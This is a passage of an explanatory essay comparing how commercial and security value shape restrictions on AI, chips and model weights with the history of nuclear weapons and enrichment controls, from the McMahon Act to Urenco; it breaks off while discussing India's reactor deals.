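# How combined commercial and security value changes the incentives to restrict a strategic technology, compared with nuclear weapons

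## What is being restricted, and why might commercial value matter?

States often try to keep certain technologies from their rivals. Nuclear weapons have been the standard example since 1945. A warhead gives its owner great military power, but nobody can lawfully buy one, so a state that refuses to share its warheads loses no sales.

Unlike nuclear weapons, many of the technologies that governments now worry about earn money as well as bringing military advantages. Examples include advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the chips that run it, satellites and jet engines. Much of the money goes to private firms, which then have a say in who gets the technology. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), following Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, lists as the first difference between the two fields that governments led the development of nuclear weapons,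 while private companies are driving AI. Such firms and the governments that regulate them have reasons to want the technology sold and reasons to want it withheld. People disagree about whether these reasons together leave the technology more or less closely held than nuclear weapons.

A restriction is any deliberate limit on access. Some restrictions are laws, such as export controls, under which a seller must get government permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad or sharing them with foreign nationals. Others are a firm's own choices about whom to sell to, on what terms, and what to keep secret. In April 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and patching software flaws, and offered it only to a short list of companies, most of them American.

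### Dual value and dual use

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs much of the American export-control system, defines a "dual-use" item in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* as one with civil applications that can also be used for military purposes, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. *Dual use export controls*, EUR-Lex's summary of the European Union's rules, applies the term to any item, including software, that can be used for both civil and military purposes. Under both definitions, an item can qualify regardless of how large its civil or military uses are. A corrosion-resistant valve can qualify because both chemical plants and makers of chemical weapons need such valves.

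"Dual-value technology" is a narrower term for a technology that brings both large commercial returns and large military or intelligence advantages. The valve brings neither on a large scale, and the warhead has no commercial market. Advanced AI has both kinds of value. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that critics of the comparison similarly describe nuclear weapons as a narrow class of military technology, but AI as a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy.

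Civil nuclear reactors and their fuel are a mixed case, between warheads and technologies with both commercial and security value. Nuclear power is a real industry, but it supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, according to *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers. Debates about it are also hard to separate from debates about weapons. The sharp contrast is therefore between a dual-value technology and a warhead.

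### Three levels of access

A supplier can let a recipient use a technology as a service, own a copy of it, or gain the ability to make it. Each step gives the recipient more than the last and is harder for the supplier to reverse.

A country that buys electricity from a neighbour's reactor has that power only as long as the neighbour keeps supplying it. A country that owns the reactor controls the electricity but may still depend on someone else for fuel. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, by the physicist John Holdren (2026), explains that Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's only power reactor, at Bushehr, and removes it after use. A country with its own enrichment plant can use the same machines to make reactor fuel or the explosive material for a bomb. Iran also built enrichment capacity, and Holdren thinks it most likely had a mixture of motives: a weapon option, insurance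 against a Russian cutoff, and a start on fuelling later reactors.

Governments that export nuclear equipment consider this last step the dangerous one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) ask them to show restraint in exporting enrichment plants, and to supply established designs only on terms that do not allow the buyer to replicate the plant. A buyer can therefore own an enrichment plant without being able to build another. The distinction between having a copy and having the know-how appears again within the enrichment business.

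AI has the same three levels. A customer of a paid service sends requests to a model on the company's computers, and the company can raise the price, monitor use or close the account. Someone who holds the model's weights can run and alter it on private machines without the company monitoring them, though they still need chips and electricity. An organisation that can train a model of that quality does not need the supplier and can also build the next model.

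### Enrichment, chips, weights and distillation

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Centrifuges spin uranium gas so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward, and a chain of hundreds or thousands of centrifuges removes it a little at a time. Most power reactors run on fuel with about 5 percent uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer more than 90 percent. Holdren calculates that uranium at 5 percent has already had 71 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach 93 percent. This is because most of the uranium-238 has been removed by then. Natural uranium has about 142 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and reactor fuel has 19. By Holdren's figures, the centrifuges that feed one large reactor for a year could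 instead produce the material for about fifteen bombs of the simplest type.

Advanced chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of calculations in parallel, and companies use many thousands of them in a large data centre to train and run AI models. Very few firms can produce them. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia dominates their design and TSMC, in Taiwan, dominates their manufacture, for which it needs machines made by ASML in the Netherlands. Because the chips are physical, scarce and expensive, some people see them as AI's nearest equivalent to enriched uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) builds on this comparison, proposing that states get access to the best chips if they accept common safeguards and lose it if they don't.

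Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large model has billions of them, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs are good. The finished weights are stored in a computer file that costs almost nothing to copy, though producing it may have been very expensive. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These models are called open-weight models, and their developers cannot take back copies that have been downloaded.

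In distillation, a developer sends many requests to a stronger AI model and trains its own model on the answers, which gives it some of the stronger model's abilities. *Cut Off*, Leicht's May 2026 essay on access to AI, cites reports that distillation accounts for part of the success of developers six to nine months behind the leaders, such as China's DeepSeek. Even a customer with the lowest level of access, who only buys answers, can therefore use them to help train a rival model, whereas buying electricity from a nuclear reactor doesn't help the buyer learn to build one.

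### Excludability, diffusion and relative gains

How well any restriction works depends on what economists call excludability, which is how easily a holder can keep others from obtaining or using something. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, pointed out that excludability depends on law as well as technology. The owner of a computer program, for example, can exclude others through a legal ban on copying or through encryption. Romer distinguished excludability from whether a good is "nonrival", meaning that one person's use of it in no way limits another's. A design is nonrival because, once it exists, people can use it as often as they like, and copying it costs very little compared with creating it.

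Model weights are nonrival in this way, but the paid service is not, because each answer takes up time on scarce chips. Leicht stresses that leading developers keep running short of chips, so serving one customer more can mean serving another less. An AI company can therefore have a commercial reason to ration its service even though copying the weights would cost it nothing.

Much of the disagreement about restricting AI is over whether anyone can exclude rivals from the technology as a whole. A commentary in AI Frontiers contrasts AI with nuclear technology, which requires plutonium or enriched uranium, materials that few can get. The commentary argues that chips are the closest thing AI has to such an input, but that smugglers have moved them into China on a large scale and better algorithms can make up for some of the shortage. The proposal to trade chips for safeguards, however, depends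 on the best chips being scarce enough to bargain with.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology to new holders, whether by sale, copying, theft, the movement of people or independent invention. A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research institute RAND, treats diffusion as falling cost. After a developer demonstrates an AI capability, better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge make it cheaper to reproduce, so more actors find it worth the price. A restriction can therefore weaken even if its rules don't change.

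Having a lead in a technology is different from restricting access to it. A firm may sell to everyone and still stay ahead by improving the technology faster than its customers can copy it. Even a total export ban may not preserve a government's lead, because a rival can invent the technology independently.

Relative gains explain why a government might block a sale that benefits both sides. Suppose a chip deal leaves the seller's country 10 units better off and the buyer's country 15. Both gain in absolute terms, but the seller's country loses 5 units relative to the buyer's, which matters if the two may one day fight. An Open University course text quotes Joseph Grieco and Kenneth Waltz, two realist scholars of international relations, for the view that states attend to relative gains because their security depends on them. Robert Powell, a political scientist, attributed this concern to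 the constraints states face rather than to a fixed preference. If Powell is right, a state's concern about a rival's gains could change from one decade to the next even if its aims stayed the same.

### What makes an asset strategic

Officials use the word "strategic" freely, and usually mean little more by it than "important". Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, gave it a stricter sense, meant to pick out the goods and technologies that need attention from the highest levels of the state:

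*strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization*

Importance means economic or military usefulness. An externality is an effect that an actor, such as a firm or a single branch of the armed forces, doesn't take into account because it falls on someone else. Nationalization here means the degree to which the effect favours one nation over its rivals, not state ownership. An effect of this kind on a nation's position is called a rivalrous externality. "Rivalrous" refers to competition between nations, whereas Romer's "rival" refers to use.

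Because the terms multiply, a low score on any of them lowers the product. Modern steel is important, but ordinary markets supply it adequately. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that 35 nations are building together, is important and far too big for any firm to build alone, but the knowledge it produces will spread across countries. Aircraft engines score highly on all three terms. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry but hardly strategic, because most nations can build it or buy something like it.

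Ding and Dafoe describe three ways in which such externalities arise. In the cumulative logic, experience and scale create high barriers to entry. Their example is again the aircraft engine. They noted in 2021 that China's defence firms still trailed the best producers despite government support, because research was expensive and the learning curve steep. The infrastructure logic covers technologies whose benefits spread through a whole economy or military, so the firms that pay for them collect only part of the return. Between 1850 and 1890, American railroads made it easier for workers to move, factories to grow and food to be transported, but the railroad companies could not charge for all of these benefits.

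The dependency logic applies when a country relies on a few foreign suppliers for something it cannot easily replace. Before the First World War, Germany bought nitrates for its explosives from Chile, which produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply. A British naval blockade then stopped the shipments. Private importers have little reason to protect a whole country against such a cutoff.

One technology can fall under several logics, and these can conflict. Chips fall under all three. When Winston Churchill considered moving the Royal Navy from coal to oil, he weighed faster ships with a longer range against relying on distant oilfields instead of British coal mines.

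Ding and Dafoe note in a footnote that even nuclear weapons may score low on externality if states have already internalized all the effects, meaning that whoever makes the decision also has to count its effects. This is largely true of warheads. The government pays for them, guards them, decides who else may have them, and answers for the nation's security if it decides badly. No private seller profits while the country bears the risk. So although the importance of nuclear weapons is about as high as it can be, their externality is close to zero, and so is the product. The formula measures how much a government would miss by leaving the matter to others, and the government already controls its own arsenal.

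An AI company receives the revenue from a sale, but the whole country bears the loss if the sale helps a rival state, and that loss doesn't appear in the company's accounts. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, starts from the premise that private firms lead the field, so their commercial incentives will affect how AI spreads and, in turn, American security. A firm's interests can also conflict with its government's when the firm holds back something the government wants sold.

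### Two rival theses

Commercial value lengthens a lead according to the withholding thesis and shortens it according to the diffusion thesis. Much of the support for the withholding thesis comes from Leicht, who expects security worries, fear of distillation, scarce chips and government pressure to reinforce one another until only a favoured few have full access to the best models, an outcome he regrets. But his argument is about access, and it takes a further step to conclude that scarce access lengthens a lead. The fullest source for the diffusion thesis is AI Frontiers, which argues that companies need to make their models widely available to profit, and that export controls themselves reward whoever finds a substitute.

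Both views are consistent with a firm wanting to sell its service and guard the model weights. They differ on which motive is stronger, and on how much a restriction can achieve against people who would profit from evading it.

The withholding thesis:

1. A warhead has security value and no lawful market, so a state has only security reasons to withhold it.
2. A dual-value technology also earns profits, and those profits are larger while competitors lack it.
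3. Firms therefore guard it for the sake of profit, and governments guard it for the sake of security.
4. A restriction with two motives behind it is tighter and lasts longer than a restriction with one.
5. So a lead in a dual-value technology lasts longer than a lead in nuclear weapons.

The diffusion thesis:

1. A firm earns most of its money from a dual-value technology by letting other people use it.
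2. Every sale gives outsiders something to study, copy or steal.
3. The prospect of profit also draws in competitors who would never have tried to build a bomb, and pays for their research.
4. A restriction raises the reward for anyone who can smuggle the technology or make a substitute.
5. So a lead in a dual-value technology is shorter than a lead in nuclear weapons.

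## Why did nuclear states withhold a weapon they could not sell?

The withholding thesis starts from the premise that a state with nuclear weapons has only security reasons to keep them from others. For a powerful state those reasons are strong, and in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) the political scientist Matthew Kroenig lists five. Kroenig counts a state as powerful relative to another if it could invade the other. Once the weaker state has a bomb, invading it becomes far more dangerous, and threats to invade are no longer very credible. A regional crisis may draw in the powerful state because its forces can reach the area. The powerful state must also devote diplomatic, military and intelligence effort to the problem. Finally, its promises of protection give it less influence, since allies with their own bombs depend on it less.

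A state that could never have invaded a country loses little when that country acquires nuclear weapons. Kroenig argued in 2010 that this was why Russia and China were reluctant to press Iran over its nuclear programme. He thought they understood the threat but were less exposed to it than the United States. American officials tended to blame the two countries' economic interests in Iran, or their failure to understand the threat.

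And because warheads have no market, no firm lobbies the government for permission to export them.

Even a crude first weapon matters a great deal. A state with one working bomb may already make an invader hesitate, whereas an engine maker has to come close to the best engine on sale before airlines will buy from it. A nuclear power therefore can't protect its freedom of action just by having better bombs than everyone else. But a new nuclear state may not be able to deliver a bomb in wartime until several years after its first test, as the historian Hal Brands notes in one of the reviews that Thomas Maddux (2017) introduces in *Article Review Forum 68*. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, but its V-bomber force was only coming into service in 1956, with a few fission bombs. By then its government had already decided that it needed a hydrogen bomb too, because both superpowers had one.

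### A state monopoly on knowledge

The United States wrote its policy into law a year after Hiroshima. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, often called the McMahon Act, created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Nobody could make, transfer or acquire an atomic weapon without the Commission's authorisation. The Act also banned new patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing their explosive material, revoked existing ones, and compensated the holders.

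Warheads had no lawful market partly because Congress chose to rule one out before it could form, and not only because of the nature of the weapon.

The Act put knowledge under the same control. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing the explosive material, and on using that material to generate power, except what the Commission decided was safe to publish. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. Anyone who did so to give a foreign nation an advantage could face twenty years in prison.

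The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 covered power generation as well as weapons, which shows that Congress had commerce in mind. The Act names higher living standards and free competition among its aims, but puts them below the "paramount objective" of defence. It also banned any exchange with other nations about industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This choice was fairly easy because there was not yet an atomic power industry to object.

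### Britain's exclusion

Britain had a better claim to American atomic knowledge than any other country. In 1940, two émigré physicists in Birmingham worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make an extremely efficient explosive. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* recounts that Britain became the first state to decide to acquire a bomb the following year. But it lacked the steel and skilled workers to build even a pilot plant in wartime, and its scientists later joined the American project.

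The wartime atomic agreements between Britain and the United States covered commercial as well as military uses. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain gave up any claim to industrial or commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair, on the grounds that the United States was bearing most of the cost of production. Arneson, a State Department official, quotes the clause in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. At Hyde Park in 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after the war, but Roosevelt told nobody in his government. According to the UK Defence Journal, Senator McMahon later apologised to Churchill and said that his Atomic Energy Act would never have passed if people had known of the Hyde Park agreement in 1946.

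In November 1945 President Truman signed a promise of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. He later told Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, that these words covered only basic science and did not oblige him to hand over designs for plants. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada while McMahon's bill was going through Congress. The bill's section on information, first titled "Dissemination of Information", became "Control of Information".

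American officials worried that plants in Britain would be exposed in a future war. They also knew that the British scientists returning home made Britain the next most likely country to build a bomb. According to *What's the Context?* (2022), by the British government's historians, the officials did not think helping Britain was in American interests. This fits the last of Kroenig's five reasons, since an ally with its own bomb needs less protection.

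The refusal did not stop Britain from building a bomb. A committee of ministers that met only once approved the project on 8 January 1947. The spending ministers were absent, and those present knew that the country could not afford it. But NATO was still more than two years away, and Britain could be sure of having an atomic deterrent only if it made one.

The United States became more flexible when Britain had something to offer. Britain was receiving half of the available uranium ore, more than it could use, while the American programme was running short. In a January 1948 deal, the United States obtained most of the ore and agreed to exchange information in nine technical areas. *Public Law 235* (1951) amended the Act to allow some restricted data to be shared with other nations under certain conditions. Lasting cooperation resumed only in 1958, six years after Britain's first test and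 a year after the Soviet Sputnik satellites had made the American defence establishment feel vulnerable. By then the United States could no longer keep Britain from becoming a nuclear power, and it had more use for a strong ally.

### A short monopoly and a small club

The Act did more to cut off Britain, an ally, than the Soviet Union, the main rival. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima and before Britain had one. Carl Robichaud, who has long worked on nuclear security for philanthropic foundations, writes in the magazine Asterisk that an American intelligence report earlier that year had given 1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most likely. Brown attributes much of the Soviet success to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos and later in the British programme who passed secrets to Moscow. Fuchs acquired the material at Los Alamos during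 the joint project, so the Act came too late to keep it from him.

The United States had nuclear weapons four years before the Soviet Union and seven years before Britain. Those gaps measure how soon other states followed, but not how many eventually did. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

Far fewer states have built nuclear weapons than forecasters in the 1960s expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have a nuclear capability by the 1970s. He drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who named eight states that might get the bomb by 1973. Four eventually did (China, Israel, India and South Africa), and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, never built any.

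Jet engines, radar and electronic computers date from the same decade as the bomb, and they spread around the world. Robichaud argues that the bomb did not because most states weighed the costs and benefits and decided against building one. North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa showed that even countries of modest means could build a bomb if they were determined enough, and about two dozen countries keep some of the necessary capacity as a hedge. If Robichaud is right, reducing demand for the bomb did more to keep the number of nuclear states small than denying the technology to those who wanted it.

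### Protection in place of possession

A nuclear state can make the bomb less attractive to an ally by offering its main benefit without the weapon. Under a security guarantee, the nuclear state promises to defend the ally, so the ally's enemies have to fear nuclear retaliation. Of the three levels of access, this is closest to a service. The ally is protected for as long as the guarantor chooses, and learns nothing about making bombs. Robichaud describes these arrangements as transactional. A state had to give up its own nuclear ambitions to be protected by NATO or the Soviet Union.

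Some statistical evidence suggests that security guarantees work. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) covers 156 countries between 1945 and 2000. Its main estimate implies that countries in a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state had about one-sixth the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons that otherwise similar countries had. But the estimate only just passes a loose test of statistical significance, and the effect is no longer significant when the analysis covers only the 18 countries that had weapons programmes. Brands also wonders how much the promise of protection itself mattered. West Germany and South Korea hosted American troops, which made the promise easier to believe.

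Guarantees were one of many tools the United States used to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, an effort the historian Francis Gavin calls "inhibition." His *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) groups together policies that scholars had rarely connected, including treaties, alliances, sanctions and preventive military action. Gavin argues that the United States used them on friends and enemies to protect itself from nuclear attack and to keep its freedom of action. In the 1950s, for example, it tried to stop the European Atomic Energy Community from building its own plant for separating nuclear material. When Israel, South Africa and Pakistan went ahead with their weapons, it pressed them to keep the weapons hidden and not to test them.

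Inhibition was a strong motive for the United States, but it competed with others, which limited the pressure on friends. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". Julia Macdonald, who reviewed Gavin's article, accepts that the United States went further than people often think, but suspects that it was less tough on valuable allies.

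### Why the superpowers worked together

Although they were Cold War rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and enforced it together. One account is that the treaty was a grand bargain, in which most states willingly gave up the bomb because they preferred that neither they nor their neighbours have it. Another is that it was a cartel of nuclear powers that forced other states to comply.

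*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) argues that nonproliferation depended on both voluntary compliance and coercion. A few states wanted the bomb whatever anyone else did, so the superpowers had to coerce them, which they could manage only because most states complied without being forced. The superpowers also had to act together, because if Washington had restrained its allies while Moscow armed its own, the burden would have fallen on Washington and given Moscow the advantage.

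Coe and Vaynman attribute the superpowers' change of heart to trouble with allies. France became harder to manage within NATO once it had the bomb, and China quarrelled with Moscow. Both superpowers concluded that a nuclear-armed ally was less useful than they had supposed. Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke its rules. They found support for it and concluded that the treaty system had substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found.

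The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this explanation of the cause. In the late 1950s, the United States was sharing some nuclear weapons with NATO allies so freely that its control over them became dangerously weak. Nuti thinks this sharing stopped because the Soviet Union had become able to strike American territory. Washington then cared more about preventing war and wanted command of its weapons in as few hands as possible. He also thinks the Soviet Union worried more about West Germany than about China. These explanations are partly compatible, but in Nuti's, withholding depends on the military balance. While the United States felt safe from attack, it was willing to give up some control for a stronger alliance.

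### States that gave help

Several states helped others to get the bomb, so security value does not always lead to withholding. In a 2009 article also called *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig used data on transfers between 1951 and 2000 to try to explain why they helped.

The article is about "sensitive" assistance, which can take three forms: help with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with building plants that could produce such material. These plants either enrich uranium or reprocess used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Power reactors, scientific exchanges, missiles and bombers don't count. Kroenig included a case only if at least two sources confirmed it. The resulting list in *Importing the Bomb* has twelve recipients and six suppliers. The best-known cases are these:

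| Supplier and recipient | Years | What the supplier provided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union to China | 1958–60 | Key parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants, and training | Chinese test in 1964 |
| France to Israel | 1959–65 | A reactor and reprocessing plant at Dimona, a weapon design, and training | First Israeli weapon by 1967 |
| China to Pakistan | 1981–86 | Highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design | First Pakistani weapon around 1990 |
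| Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea | 1987–2002 | Enrichment technology, and a weapon design for Libya | North Korean test in 2006; Libya gave up its programme |

In Kroenig's main analysis, states that received such help were about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons as similar states that did not.

Strategic factors best predicted which states gave nuclear help. States were less likely to help countries they had military power over, and more likely to help those with whom they shared an enemy. States that relied on a superpower for protection were less likely to help anyone, because they risked angering their protector. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were also less likely to help, according to *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008), a summary on the political science blog Good Authority.

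The data did not support economic explanations for nuclear assistance. Suppliers often charged little or nothing, which is hard to explain if they were seeking profit. The Soviet Union "loaned" China the parts for its plants, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 and wanted China to be able to deter one.

Israel's case is especially useful because it asked both France and the United States for help. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a report of a talk by Kroenig, the United States refused and tried to block the French assistance. Its intelligence agencies warned in 1963 that a regional clash could escalate into one between the superpowers. France did not share that worry. It was fighting a war in Algeria and expected an Israeli bomb to constrain Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser. The two governments made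 opposite decisions about the same weapon and recipient, although neither would have given up a commercial market by refusing.

Security value alone therefore does not always lead to withholding. States with a lot of freedom of action to lose reliably withhold, though even the Soviet Union made an exception for China. A weaker state can have reason to share if a new nuclear power would hurt a stronger rival. The first premise of the withholding thesis is right that the motives are about security, but those motives can favour transfer as well as refusal.

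The case against economic motives is weaker for some transfers than for others. Kroenig argues that A. Q. Khan, the scientist at the centre of Pakistan's transfers, acted with his government's acquiescence, and that senior officials hoped to make trouble for the United States. If Khan was mainly acting for himself, the strategic explanation loses one of its main cases. The full list of transfers also includes French reprocessing help to Japan, Italian help to Iraq, and German help to Brazil with both enrichment and reprocessing. Germany and Brazil had no obvious shared enemy. Germany had little to fear from a Brazilian bomb, which explains why it was free to help but not why it chose to. Enrichment and reprocessing plants also serve civilian power industries, so in cases like this one the supplier may simply have wanted the sale.

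## What happened to the parts of nuclear technology that did have a market?

Reactors, their fuel and the plants that make the fuel use the same physics as bombs, but countries have traded them since the 1950s. This allows a comparison within one field between technologies with different commercial value. Warheads have no commercial market, power reactors are among the most expensive things one country can sell another, and enrichment plants earn money from fuel but could also produce material for a bomb. The comparison is imperfect because governments owned or financed many of the sellers and often had political reasons for a sale.

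### Commercial suspicion between allies

Commercial motives limited the sharing of nuclear information before there was anything to sell. Late in 1942 the leaders of the American bomb project began to cut back what they told the British, partly for secrecy and partly because they suspected that Britain wanted the information for a postwar atomic industry. Wallace Akers, the head of the British project, added to that suspicion because he came from Imperial Chemical Industries, Britain's largest chemical company.

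Churchill settled the matter by giving up Britain's commercial claims in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* reproduces the text, in which this concession follows three mutual promises: never to use the bomb against each other, to use it against others only if both agreed, and to tell third parties nothing without the other's consent. The British and American projects then resumed exchanging information.

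The prospect of profit gave the United States another reason to withhold nuclear technology, even from a close wartime ally, which is consistent with the withholding thesis. Britain could remove that reason by giving up the profits, but American security concerns persisted after the agreement, and Congress acted on them in the 1946 Act.

### Control in place of a ban

After Hiroshima, the people who drew up plans for atomic energy proposed international control rather than a simple ban. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that they rejected a ban because it would have thrown away the benefits they hoped for. At the time, nobody had generated electricity with a reactor, and the economic value was unclear. If atomic energy had been useful only for bombs, a ban would have been the obvious proposal.

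The most detailed plan came in March 1946 from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led its consultants. Their report described bombs and peaceful power as products of "the same industry and same technology" (quoted in Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). Inspectors who visited a national enrichment plant could therefore never be sure how its owner would use it later. The committee proposed that an international authority run the dangerous stages itself, from uranium mining to enrichment, and leave the safer ones to national governments.

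Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding penalties that no great power could veto. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first outlaw atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. His proposal would have left each country in control of its own atomic industry.

The talks had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make them fail, including mistrust, conflicting interests around the world and an American government that had lost hope by mid-1946. The expected market for atomic power explains the shape of the American plan better than it explains why the talks failed.

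### Atoms for Peace

With no international authority, the United States fell back on the near-total secrecy of the 1946 Act, a policy that depended on there being no other sellers. But by the early 1950s Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden could all build reactors. According to the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), these countries had few qualms about selling what they knew and expected the superpowers to deal with any spread of weapons.

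The United States decided that it would have more influence by selling nuclear technology than by staying out of the market. In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, which offered other countries nuclear help if they gave up the bomb. The Soviet Union soon started a similar programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed American companies to own reactors and allowed the government to share civilian technology with other states under formal agreements, still called "123 agreements" after the section of the Act. FAS's *Nuclear Cooperation Agreements and Nonproliferation* explains that these agreements generally require safeguards, give the United States a say over transfers to third countries, and restrict enrichment and reprocessing. In 1957 the superpowers set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that civilian material stayed in civilian use,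 though many countries at first kept its inspectors out.

American officials saw selling peaceful nuclear technology partly as a way to control its use. Miller cites a 1957 National Security Council report which argued that American pre-eminence in the field would make other countries readier to accept safeguards. This strategy worked best where customers would have to keep buying from the United States.

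### Fuel for sale, machines kept secret

Enriched uranium was the best example of a nuclear product with a market. The bomb programme had left the United States with huge gaseous diffusion plants, which enriched uranium by pumping it as a gas through barriers with microscopic holes. Each pass let through slightly more of the lighter uranium-235. The most common American reactor design, the light-water reactor, cannot run on natural uranium, so a country that bought one also needed enriched fuel for decades. For years the United States was almost the only supplier outside the Soviet bloc.

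A customer that broke its promises could lose its fuel and then its electricity. Some buyers saw this danger. When South Korea compared bids for its first nuclear power station in the 1960s, one attraction of the British reactor was that it ran on natural uranium, which does not need enrichment. But Gheorghe recounts that American loans and political pressure won the contract for the United States. The Soviet Union used fuel to keep its own clients in much the same way.

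The gas centrifuge threatened this arrangement. It needs only a few percent of the electricity that diffusion does, and its owner can start with a small plant and add machines later. Those features appeal to fuel companies and to governments that want to build a bomb secretly. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, credits the physicist Scott Kemp with the best account of how the centrifuge, more or less abandoned during the war, became a leading proliferation concern. German and Austrian scientists captured by the Soviet Union made the design practical. One of them, Gernot Zippe, returned to the West in 1956 and rebuilt it from memory.

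The United States was already trying to stop other countries from getting centrifuges. In 1954 it blocked a company in occupied Germany from selling some to Brazil. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2015) show that Brazil would have needed many years to make enough uranium for one bomb with those machines. Washington could give orders in occupied Germany, but within a few years it had to ask for cooperation instead. John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, at first doubted that classifying centrifuge work was worthwhile, but later strongly supported it. In 1960 West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain agreed to keep their centrifuge research secret, but not to stop it.

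### Europe enters the enrichment business

*Hybrid knowledge* (Krige, 2012) reconstructs the collaboration between American and British centrifuge engineers in the 1960s. This collaboration caused trouble when Britain wanted to build a commercial centrifuge with the Dutch and the West Germans, because Britain had promised not to use what it had learned from the Americans for this purpose.

American scientists went to inspect the British designs and thought them "primitive", according to Or Rabinowitz's review of a later book by Krige (in Nuti, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2017, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 19*). Rabinowitz writes that because such poor machines were no commercial threat, the United States then formally declared that Britain had kept its word, despite glaring evidence that it had not.

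Commercial rivalry must have been part of the motive. Even a primitive centrifuge can enrich uranium for a bomb, given time, so a government worried only about proliferation should have cared much less about the centrifuge's quality. Rivalry was probably not the only motive, because Britain already had the bomb and the United States also wanted Western Europe to integrate, partly to tie West Germany to its neighbours.

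In 1970 the three European governments signed a treaty to enrich uranium together, which led to the creation of Urenco. They had good commercial reasons to want a source of fuel that Washington did not control, and they gained another in 1974, when the Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new enrichment contracts because its plants were fully booked. Customers who had bought American reactors on the understanding that the United States would supply the fuel now had reason to look elsewhere. Rabinowitz draws a related lesson from Krige's work, that refusing technology to allies can encourage them to develop it themselves or buy it from someone else.

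Urenco's centrifuges eventually enriched uranium more cheaply than the American diffusion plants. When the last of those plants closed in 2013, Urenco owned the only commercial enrichment plant left in the United States.

The new industry also leaked secrets. In the early 1970s A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist behind the transfers to Iran, Libya and North Korea, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the Urenco project. He took centrifuge designs and the names of parts suppliers back to Pakistan. A purely military programme can also have spies, as Los Alamos did, but a commercial one needs subcontractors, which is how Khan gained access.

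Urenco has guarded its know-how closely in its ordinary business. It mostly sells enrichment as a service, in which customers send uranium and get it back enriched. The French plant at Tricastin runs on centrifuges of Urenco's design, but the manufacturer supplies them as "black boxes", so the French operator has the machines without the knowledge needed to make more.

### India bargains with its suppliers

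India showed how much a buyer could gain when several sellers competed. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran its atomic programme, told each supplier enough about the others to keep it worried. In 1951 France agreed to study and then build a reactor with India over five years, under French authority. A British official complained that Britain was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". In 1955 Britain supplied the design for a better reactor and gave India more control over it.

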